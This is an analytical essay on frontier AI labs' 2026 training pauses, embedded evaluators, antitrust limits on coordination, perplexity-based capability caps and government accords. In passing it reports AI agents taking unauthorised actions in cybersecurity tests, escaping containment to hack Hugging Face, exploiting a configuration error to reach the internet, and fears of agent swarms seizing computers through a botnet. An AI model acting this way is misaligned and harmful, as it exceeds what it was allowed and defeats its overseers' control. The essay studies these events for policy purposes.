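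The safeguards may have justified the launch, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have kept Astra back longer without competition. The shortage of computers also makes it harder to judge how much was lost by pausing training. A company that cannot serve all its customers loses less from a pause if it can use some of the training chips to serve them.

### Anthropic reveals that it had paused too

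In August, Anthropic argued that its models' growing capabilities did not require an immediate pause as long as it followed its own safety rules. Around the start of September, it disclosed that it had already paused some of its work after three incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. The incidents had been made public in July.

Mills and Sabin report that Anthropic stopped outside companies' cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on these models for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the time of the announcement, though some of the riskiest tasks were still on hold pending a manual review or better monitoring.

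Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing new features. Staff could return to their old jobs only after their team met set security goals. This was a real sacrifice, but it probably didn't hurt sales straight away. Customers were paying for models that already existed, so any damage from slower training would show up later.

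Anthropic announced its pause two weeks after OpenAI did, but it paused in response to incidents of its own. The two companies probably slowed down for similar reasons, and OpenAI's announcement may have affected only how much Anthropic chose to say. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the reassignment of engineers began in April, well before either company's accidents became public.

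A third possible influence was the July letter to Washington from people in the industry. Nolan reports that some in the industry credited it with both pauses. One of them, Roon, a pseudonymous commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, wrote that next time companies should act "before there's any absurd loss of control events".

Nolan also thinks the two companies were competing to look more careful, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left for a better model. This is partly the race to the top that Amodei describes. But a company gets good publicity only for restraint it announces. Anthropic did not announce its pause until most of the work had resumed, so OpenAI and Google could not have matched it while it lasted.

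Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. He wanted all frontier companies to slow down in a way that others could predict and verify, instead of each deciding case by case. He said the companies still seemed to lack serious controls to prevent accidents.

### OpenAI pauses again, and keeps launching products

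OpenAI had to stop again within weeks. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 23 October, after cutting off internet access for frontier training. The pause therefore lasted three to eight weeks, depending on when in September it began.

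The second escape suggests that the two-week pause in the summer was too short to fix the problem. OpenAI had written in August that it was isolating its riskier work from the internet but that many projects had not yet moved to the new system.

Anthropic kept releasing models in the meantime, launching Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Haiku 5.5 in October. It had probably planned both before OpenAI's accident, so the launches do not show that Anthropic was taking advantage of the accident. But a company that pauses can expect its competitors to continue with their plans.

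OpenAI still launched products despite its worries about training. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that at its developer conference on 29 September, OpenAI presented a range of products that made AI more persistent and independent, including a new personal assistant. While Altman was on stage, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

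If that report is right, OpenAI passed up a chance to be cautious when it would have required little sacrifice, and slowed down only after an accident forced it to. The pauses would still have been useful, but they would be weaker evidence of how the company weighs safety against speed when nothing has gone wrong yet.

Altman had said two weeks earlier that putting more effort into safety would be worth the cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). His reason was that people needed to be confident that American companies were developing AI responsibly. Investors may want that confidence as much as the public does, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

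### What Anthropic held back in November

On 30 November Amodei announced the broadest set of voluntary delays so far. He said that, unlike the summer's pauses, these did not follow an accident.

In the best-known case, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Training had not yet started, though several headlines described this as a delay to the model's release. Amodei said the company needed at least six weeks to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Rojas reports that smaller research projects are continuing, and that Amodei expects them to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay".

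Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that this delayed some launches, without naming them. The pause cannot have covered every new model that autumn, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Amodei added that Anthropic had limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and improved its monitoring.

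Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Finally, Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens had already moved in recent months, with no date for their return, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This may set Anthropic back more than the other measures, because the researchers may not return to their old jobs for years, while computers left idle for six weeks can be used again right afterward.

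Outsiders cannot easily check whether the pretraining delay is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the announcement asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and planned to spend the time on their later training anyway, which would make the "delay" a normal part of its schedule. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Anthropic now has outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture working inside the company, which makes a simple lie riskier. But a company could also sincerely describe a delay as a sacrifice even if it suited its schedule.

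### Six weeks or three days?

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate a much smaller effect. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days in their model, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

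Both can be right because they are talking about different things. Amodei is describing Anthropic's position against its competitors. If its next model reaches customers six weeks late, a rival could have the best product on the market for those six weeks. The AI Futures Project is estimating when AI becomes dangerous, which depends on how fast research progresses.

A delay to one training run does not stop research. Staff can keep testing ideas on smaller models, and when the big run starts in January it can use whatever they have learned since November. Research loses only the extra speed that the new model would have provided during the six weeks. As a rough calculation (not the one the AI Futures Project uses), suppose the new model would make research faster by a fraction $g$, and the company gets it $D$ days late. The research lost is then about

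$$g \times D \text{ days.}$$

If the new model would speed up research by 6%, a 42-day delay sets progress back by $0.06 \times 42 \approx 2.5$ days. If it would speed up research by 50%, the same delay sets progress back by 21 days. A six-week delay may therefore matter little now but a great deal later, when AI does most of the research and each new model speeds up work on the next one more.

The same reasoning explains why Lifland is more impressed by the 14-day wait, although it sounds like a smaller concession. Anthropic would have to wait again for every new model. If ten successive models each made research 10% faster, waiting 14 days for each would delay its research by $10 \times 0.1 \times 14 = 14$ days in total.

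The AI Futures Project's own model gives a similar result if companies keep up the wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research:

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

These are medians from wide ranges. The longer wait has such a large effect partly because Lifland generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland favours pausing AI research altogether, so he has a reason to find Anthropic's measures too small. But he estimates a larger effect for the 14-day wait than Anthropic's critics might expect, so he is less likely to have chosen his numbers to embarrass the company.

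The value of the delay depends on how much harder to steal and better aligned Anthropic's next model turns out to be, which neither number measures. If a thief stole the weights of Anthropic's best model, a rival or a foreign government could gain months of progress in a day. Spending six weeks to prevent that could be worthwhile even if it postponed dangerous capabilities by only 2 days. Anthropic has not said what results would satisfy it.

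### Did investors punish the delay?

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November, shortly after Amodei published his essay. Based on the company's $1.75 trillion value at the end of its first day of trading, that is a gain of about $120 billion.

Investors may have been reacting to something other than Anthropic's caution, since the delay was not entirely news. On the day the shares began trading, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported that Anthropic's prospectus already mentioned delaying pretraining of a new frontier model by more than a month to guard against theft. This was probably the same delay, so investors who had read the prospectus had taken it into account before Amodei wrote about it.

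Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. Anthropic did not confirm them, and some experts thought them exaggerated, but traders who believed them might have bought its shares because its model seemed so powerful. One morning's opening price, less than two weeks after a company's listing, is also weak evidence.

Still, the rise suggests that the stock market doesn't make a short delay impossible. Anthropic had warned in the prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth. When it told investors about a six-week delay and the loss of more than 100 people from its model-building teams, its share price did not fall at the opening. Investors might react quite differently to a delay of a year, or to one that let OpenAI take Anthropic's customers.

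### Why keeping a model private does not slow the race

A company that withholds a model from the public can still use it to build the next one. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. In September, OpenAI described how AI was speeding up the company's research (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

Suppose a new model makes research 50% faster, but its developer decides it is too dangerous to sell. If staff still use it for six months, they do nine months' work. The public is safer from criminals who would have misused the model, but the model's successor arrives three months sooner than if the model had never been built.

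Secrecy can even help the developer get further ahead. Computers that would have served customers can run experiments instead, and rivals without access to a model cannot copy its abilities by training on its answers. The developer loses income from sales, which would eventually limit how many computers it could buy. But investors have provided tens of billions of dollars at a time, so a company can probably do without the income from one model for a while.

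On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed their company could release its strongest models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

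OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said that Anthropic itself might slow down or hold back. OpenAI had not released the model that broke into Hugging Face in July, which supports Anthropic's point about internal models.

Employees are the only people who have used these models much, so their fears are evidence that the models are dangerous. They are not proof, and the employees who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. If the employees are right, ending general releases would keep customers from misusing the models, but the models themselves would still be dangerous. It would also hide progress from the public and from rivals, who might assume they are far behind and speed up.

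Only a few of the measures taken in 2026 dealt with internal use. OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models internally during its autumn pause, and Anthropic restricted its staff's use of one model. Of these measures, only Anthropic's 14-day wait is meant to apply to future models. It covers capabilities research, so staff could presumably still use a new model for safety research from the first day. The two kinds of research can overlap. For example, a better way of training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful.

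### Did one company's restraint change what the others did?

Amodei writes that at many points Anthropic has given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission, and he believes that its example pushes competitors to raise their standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, but says that at other times it does not, and that sometimes it has little choice. He also argues that a leading company like Anthropic encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices.

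The record so far fits either view, since every response by a rival has at least one other plausible explanation.

| What a company held back | What others did next | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI kept back the full GPT-2 for nine months in 2019 | Two graduates published a copy | The method was already public |
| Anthropic kept Claude private in 2022 | OpenAI launched ChatGPT | OpenAI feared that a rival would launch first |
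| Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to partners from April 2026 | OpenAI also began to release some models to partners first | OpenAI's own models had become dangerous |
| OpenAI paused some training in summer 2026 | Anthropic announced that it had paused too | Anthropic had had accidents of its own |
| OpenAI paused frontier training again in autumn 2026 | Anthropic released new models | Anthropic had probably planned them already |
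| Anthropic delayed pretraining in November 2026 | OpenAI proposed limits on AI the same day | OpenAI had probably been working on the proposal for some time |

To show that one company's restraint caused another's, we would need to know what the second company had planned. If Google, for example, postponed a large training run from December to February because of Amodei's essay, the public wouldn't see the change, because companies rarely announce when they start training. If Google instead moved the run forward to take advantage of Anthropic's delay, the public would see only a new model months later, and couldn't tell whether it was early.

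Because of the missing information, neither Anthropic can prove that its example has slowed anyone down, nor can its critics prove that rivals used its six-week delay to get ahead. Competitors kept selling and releasing products during every delay in 2026, and no company publicly said it was slowing down because another had.

OpenAI's statement of 30 November was the closest to a reply to Amodei, but the company did not follow his example. Altman and Brockman wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. They wanted limits that would apply to all developers.

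The cases do show more about why companies pause. OpenAI's two training pauses and Anthropic's summer pause all followed accidents, which gave both companies a reason to stop regardless of what their rivals did. An escaped agent can damage its developer's systems and reputation, so fixing the problem is in the company's interest even during a race. Anthropic's November delay is the better test of whether competition allows restraint, because by Amodei's account no accident forced it. If OpenAI or Google postponed a training run in early 2027 without an accident of its own, and cited Anthropic's delay as a reason, that would be the first good evidence that restraint can spread between frontier companies.

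## Can the companies agree to slow down together?

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted to be able to pause later rather than to pause now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

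By the end of the first day 1,134 people had signed, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from elsewhere. Almost a quarter of them withheld their names. Google has far more employees than Anthropic, so a much smaller share of its staff signed, although most Google employees do not work on frontier models. The programmer Simon Willison later gave the total number of signatories as 1,324.

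Several signatories were senior enough to influence their companies. They included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and chief science officer Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. But they signed as individuals, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has since argued against a coordinated approach.

According to Axios, the signatories said no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure." Experts told Nolan that staff therefore wanted a neutral, government-backed way to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

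This claim soon proved slightly too strong, when OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work without waiting for the other. But neither has tried slowing down alone for long.

OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, and Sam Altman said it had helped shape the wording. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Mowshowitz thinks the work has to start well before then, because companies that leave it too late will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. He is probably right that verification tools take time to build. But supporting the ability to slow down one day requires almost nothing of a company, and it can keep racing in the meantime.

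### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further in September and asked the industry to slow down now. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to work on alignment.

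Amodei changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also worked together like a "fanatically devoted collective", and he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

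1. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company gives outside assessors ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this step alone and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress.
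3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify them.

Training would continue under the plan, and Amodei expects that progress would still seem fast. Companies would have to take enough time to make each model safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei admits that some useful forms of coordination under the second step are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

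### When slowing down together is illegal

The main legal challenge is competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Managers can go to prison for serious violations, and customers can sue for three times what they lost. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to release nothing new for six months, customers would get worse products than they would under competition, which is the kind of harm the law exists to prevent.

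Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers had argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The court replied, in effect, that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and that an industry could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself was unsafe. The argument for letting AI companies agree to slow down is similar to the one the court rejected.

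The government has also treated joint delay of a technology as an antitrust violation. In 1969 it accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back devices that reduced pollution, and they settled the case. A court might treat AI companies differently, because they would be delaying something dangerous rather than a safety improvement. But no court has ruled on an agreement to slow AI development, and a cautious lawyer would not want their company to be the first to test one.

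Companies have more freedom to set common safety standards than to agree on when to train or release a model. A company can also announce its own policy and hope that others follow, as Anthropic does. Rivals can lobby the government together for a rule that binds them all. *Pacing the Frontier* was a request to the government, which is probably the safest form for a joint statement.

The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to sue over a proposed agreement, but customers could still sue. Only Congress could remove that risk completely.

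Companies in a prisoner's dilemma need a penalty for breaking their agreement, and they would normally create one by signing a contract. But courts do not enforce contracts that violate competition law, so a company that broke an illegal agreement would owe its partners nothing.

A company that would rather not slow down can also use competition law as an excuse. The law restricts agreements between companies, but it doesn't stop a company from slowing down by itself.

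### What an evaluator inside the company can check

Anthropic promised in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators, who now come from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, will also monitor measurements such as how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

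Some promises are easy to check with that access. Pretraining a frontier model occupies a huge number of chips for weeks, so an evaluator who could see what the computers were doing would know whether Anthropic had started its next run before January. Checking that Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research is harder, because the evaluator would have to know what each team was using the model for. Whether the company's alignment work is good enough to resume training is a matter of judgement.

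The measurements also require judgement. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, but the company used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work. An evaluator can repeat the calculation and still disagree with Anthropic about what counts as leading.

METR faced this kind of difficulty in October, when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published report, and METR had the right to disclose that information had been removed. Better access let METR see the evidence that Anthropic removed, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together.

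Secrecy would be less of an obstacle to an agreement between companies than it is to a public report. Anthropic's rivals would not need to see its research if someone they trusted confirmed that it had kept its word. If METR worked inside every frontier company, it could tell each one whether the others were complying without revealing their secrets. This would work for a promise such as "no pretraining before January", which a company either keeps or breaks, but it would work badly for a promise to be careful.

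Evaluators also depend on what employees tell them. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak after a dispute over how he had communicated with METR, and his dismissal may make other employees hesitate to answer evaluators' questions.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. Those supervisors work for a public authority that can order a bank to change and punish it if it refuses, while METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Even with that power, supervisors who had identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank did not make it fix them before it collapsed in 2023.

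The two-company example from earlier shows how detection and punishment work together. Each company there gained 23 by racing, where the whole prize was worth 100. If evaluators catch a cheat with probability $q$ and the penalty is $F$, cheating stops paying only when

$$qF > 23.$$

If evaluators caught half of all cheats, the penalty would have to be more than 46, nearly half the prize, to deter cheating. With no penalty, even perfect detection would not deter it. In a stag hunt, by contrast, evaluators alone could be enough.

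### OpenAI's limit on capability

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would limit how capable a model may be instead of how fast a company may improve it. According to Constantin's summary, Altman and Greg Brockman set out two principles. First, developers should agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and could loosen them as safety methods and human abilities improve. Second, a company should have to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

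OpenAI would keep the limits even if it solved alignment. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman as writing that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This position goes further than most safety frameworks, which permit a model of any ability as long as the safeguards are good enough. But Altman and Brockman did not say who would check that companies obeyed the limits, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

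To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". (The measure has nothing to do with the AI search company of the same name.) A language model reads text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Suppose it gave the $N$ tokens that actually came next the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_N$. Its perplexity is

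$$\left(\frac{1}{p_1} \times \frac{1}{p_2} \times \dots \times \frac{1}{p_N}\right)^{1/N}.$$

A model that gives each correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as though it were always choosing among four equally likely words. A model that gives one correct word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8 also scores 4, because $\sqrt{2 \times 8} = 4$. A perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss, so a perplexity of 4 is a loss of about 1.39.

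Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict better, and that other techniques mainly harness that intelligence. He also published OpenAI's loss figures, although they show competitors where the company stands. OpenAI measured the losses on its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that OpenAI's models assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.7, which would be a probability of about 50%.

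A limit on loss applies to a model as soon as pretraining produces it, so a company could not get around it by keeping the model for internal use, as it could with a promise about releases. A limit on loss may also work better than a limit on computing power. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus pointed out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computers more efficiently, which a limit on computing power would not restrict.

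Knowing where to set the limit is harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. If so, a limit of 0.7 might stop a harmless model or permit a dangerous one, and developers would find out only by building the model.

### Kaplan's three objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Kaplan (2026) welcomed Pachocki's post and shared Anthropic's loss curve in return. He called loss an excellent research tool but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

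His first is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces the figures he used for four OpenAI models, together with their scores on an index of general capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

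If the companies had agreed not to build a model with a loss below 0.88, they would have given up GPT-4.5 but could still have built o3, which was more capable. Three of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed a similar gap in OpenAI's graph, where pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training.

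The second drawback Kaplan describes is that a company can alter the model's score by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. For example, it could leave some source code out of the training data so that the model scores worse on a test made of source code and stays within the limit.

The third is that a limit on loss would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. This may be the most serious of the three, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused reinforcement learning after their accidents in the summer.

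Companies' scores are also hard to compare. Each laboratory measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the curves are very informative. Models also divide text into tokens differently. A neutral organisation could partly fix this by running every company's model on the same secret text and measuring the loss per character. Mowshowitz thinks it is fine to start by measuring each company's progress against its own earlier models.

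Anthropic would rather combine several measures: general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but harder to measure. Even with access to Anthropic's internal evidence, METR and Anthropic could not agree with certainty on how much AI is accelerating research. A sensible agreement might use loss as one of several limits, so that a company that kept its loss high and relied on reinforcement learning would still reach another limit. Pachocki and Kaplan are close on this, because Pachocki's proposal also allowed for measurements other than loss.

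The exchange took 12 days, and Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind". It is the clearest case so far of one frontier company prompting another to act for the sake of safety. But the companies exchanged only information, and neither agreed to slow its training.

### Companies that stay outside

In his essay on humanist superintelligence, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft called for the whole industry to coordinate, since every laboratory would have to keep its systems aligned and contained. An agreement among only some companies can still help, but how much it helps depends heavily on which companies don't join.

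Suppose the companies in an agreement are $L$ months ahead of the nearest company outside it. They slow down to a fraction $s$ of their normal speed, the outsider continues at full speed, and they stop cooperating when it catches up. That takes $L/(1-s)$ months. In that time the members make progress that would normally have taken $sL/(1-s)$ months, so the extra time they gain for safety work is

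$$\frac{L}{1-s} - \frac{sL}{1-s} = L.$$

The members gain extra time equal to their lead, however much they slow down. With a three-month lead, they could stop for three months or go at half speed for six, and gain three months either way.

Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a slowdown that left out even one strong American competitor would gain only a few months. If every American company joined, the nearest outsider would probably be Chinese and 6 to 12 months behind. That is less than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for, so his figures suggest that coordination among democratic countries would not be enough without his third step.

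The calculation overstates how quickly companies that are behind would catch up. They learn from the leaders' published work and train on their models' answers, so they would probably slow down somewhat if the leaders did. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that members would abandon the agreement long before an outsider drew level.

### What the companies have signed

The leading American companies have signed one agreement together, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both train their own models.

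The companies agreed to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
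4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer covers training, which promises about releases usually omit. The third overlaps with Amodei's embedded evaluators, but an auditor could satisfy it with occasional visits. The fourth depends on how independent the directors are. Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the votes at Meta and can replace directors who disagree with him.

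All four layers test whether a company's controls work as the company intended. None sets a common standard for how strict the controls must be, so a company with modest controls that worked properly could pass every audit. The accord also does not limit capability or the pace of development.

It creates no new legal duties either, though it leaves open the possibility that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. President Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", Basu reported.

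The most useful part of the accord may be a promise to meet regularly and set common standards. Altman has said that this work could include a discussion of perplexity. Because the White House arranged the accord, the companies may also feel safer discussing standards under it than at a private meeting, although a president's approval does not exempt them from the Sherman Act.

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

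OpenAI and Anthropic have signed both the American and French documents, Google and Meta only the American one, and Microsoft only the French one. Shared alerts could do some good. If Anthropic had learned privately in July how OpenAI's agents got out, it could have checked its own systems for the same weakness. But neither document limits how fast a company can train its next model.

### Would a shared limit protect the leaders?

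Critics who suspect the companies of wanting a cartel have a stronger case against a private agreement than against a law. Companies that agreed to delay new models would spend less on training, keep their customers longer, and face less pressure to cut prices. If they also wrote the safety standards, they could choose ones that suited their own way of working.

The usual reply is that the rules would apply only to the most advanced developers. Lawfare reports that Amodei has repeatedly asked for regulation that exempts smaller companies with less advanced AI, and an agreement among the companies could exempt them too.

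A better reply is that a limit on capability restrains whoever is ahead. If the limit were a loss of 0.75 (lower loss means a more capable model), a start-up at 0.85 could keep improving and selling better models while OpenAI, already at the limit, had to wait. The start-up's position would get stronger every month. Leaders who wanted to protect themselves would do better with rules that restrain the companies behind them, such as expensive audits for everyone or a ban on learning from the leaders' models.

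Anthropic has asked for something of the second kind. According to Willison, it did not sign an open letter in July defending models with published weights. Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban on such models, but Amodei called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", in which rivals train on Claude's answers. Distillation raises safety concerns because it can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. But stopping it would also protect Anthropic's lead, whereas a shared limit on capability would reduce that lead.

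A limit is fairer to competitors because it lets them catch up, but this also creates a danger. While the leaders waited, more companies would reach the limit, and once it rose, they would all start again from nearly the same place. In the 2013 model of the race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, so the race could resume more dangerously than before. Raising the limit in small steps, each with its own safety test, would give companies less to gain each time the race resumed.

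## Could governments set the same limit for every company?

Unlike a private agreement between AI companies, a law could carry penalties that courts would enforce, and companies that obeyed it would not be conspiring against their customers. It would also bind companies that don't want to slow down. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports Dario Amodei's warning that a single company breaking ranks could endanger everyone, even if the rest were careful. If five companies promise restraint and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all five do is $0.9^5$, or 59%.

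A binding rule also protects a careful company from losing out to a faster rival. In the earlier two-company example, a company that goes slowly alone can expect 18 while its rival expects 72. If a law makes both go slowly, each can expect 49, which is better than the 41 they get when both race. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a rule that it would not follow if its rival were free to race.

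Anthropic seems to have set itself a shorter delay than its CEO, Dario Amodei, thinks is right. It waits 14 days before a new model may help build later ones, though Amodei says it may lengthen this wait. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and the AI race.

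Even a law that bound every company would have to cover training or internal use, as well as releases, to slow the race. A company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, so a law that covered only releases would protect the public from misuse but leave companies just as eager to finish the next model first.

### What Washington has already done

The US government began with voluntary testing. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a federal institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examine major new models before release.

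President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 went further, leading to a voluntary framework that gives the government priority access to frontier models before their wider release. The administration did not publish the framework. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other groups wrote to Trump asking him to publish it. The signatories ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the free-market group Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that some details might have to stay secret, but not the standards officials could use to keep a model from the public.

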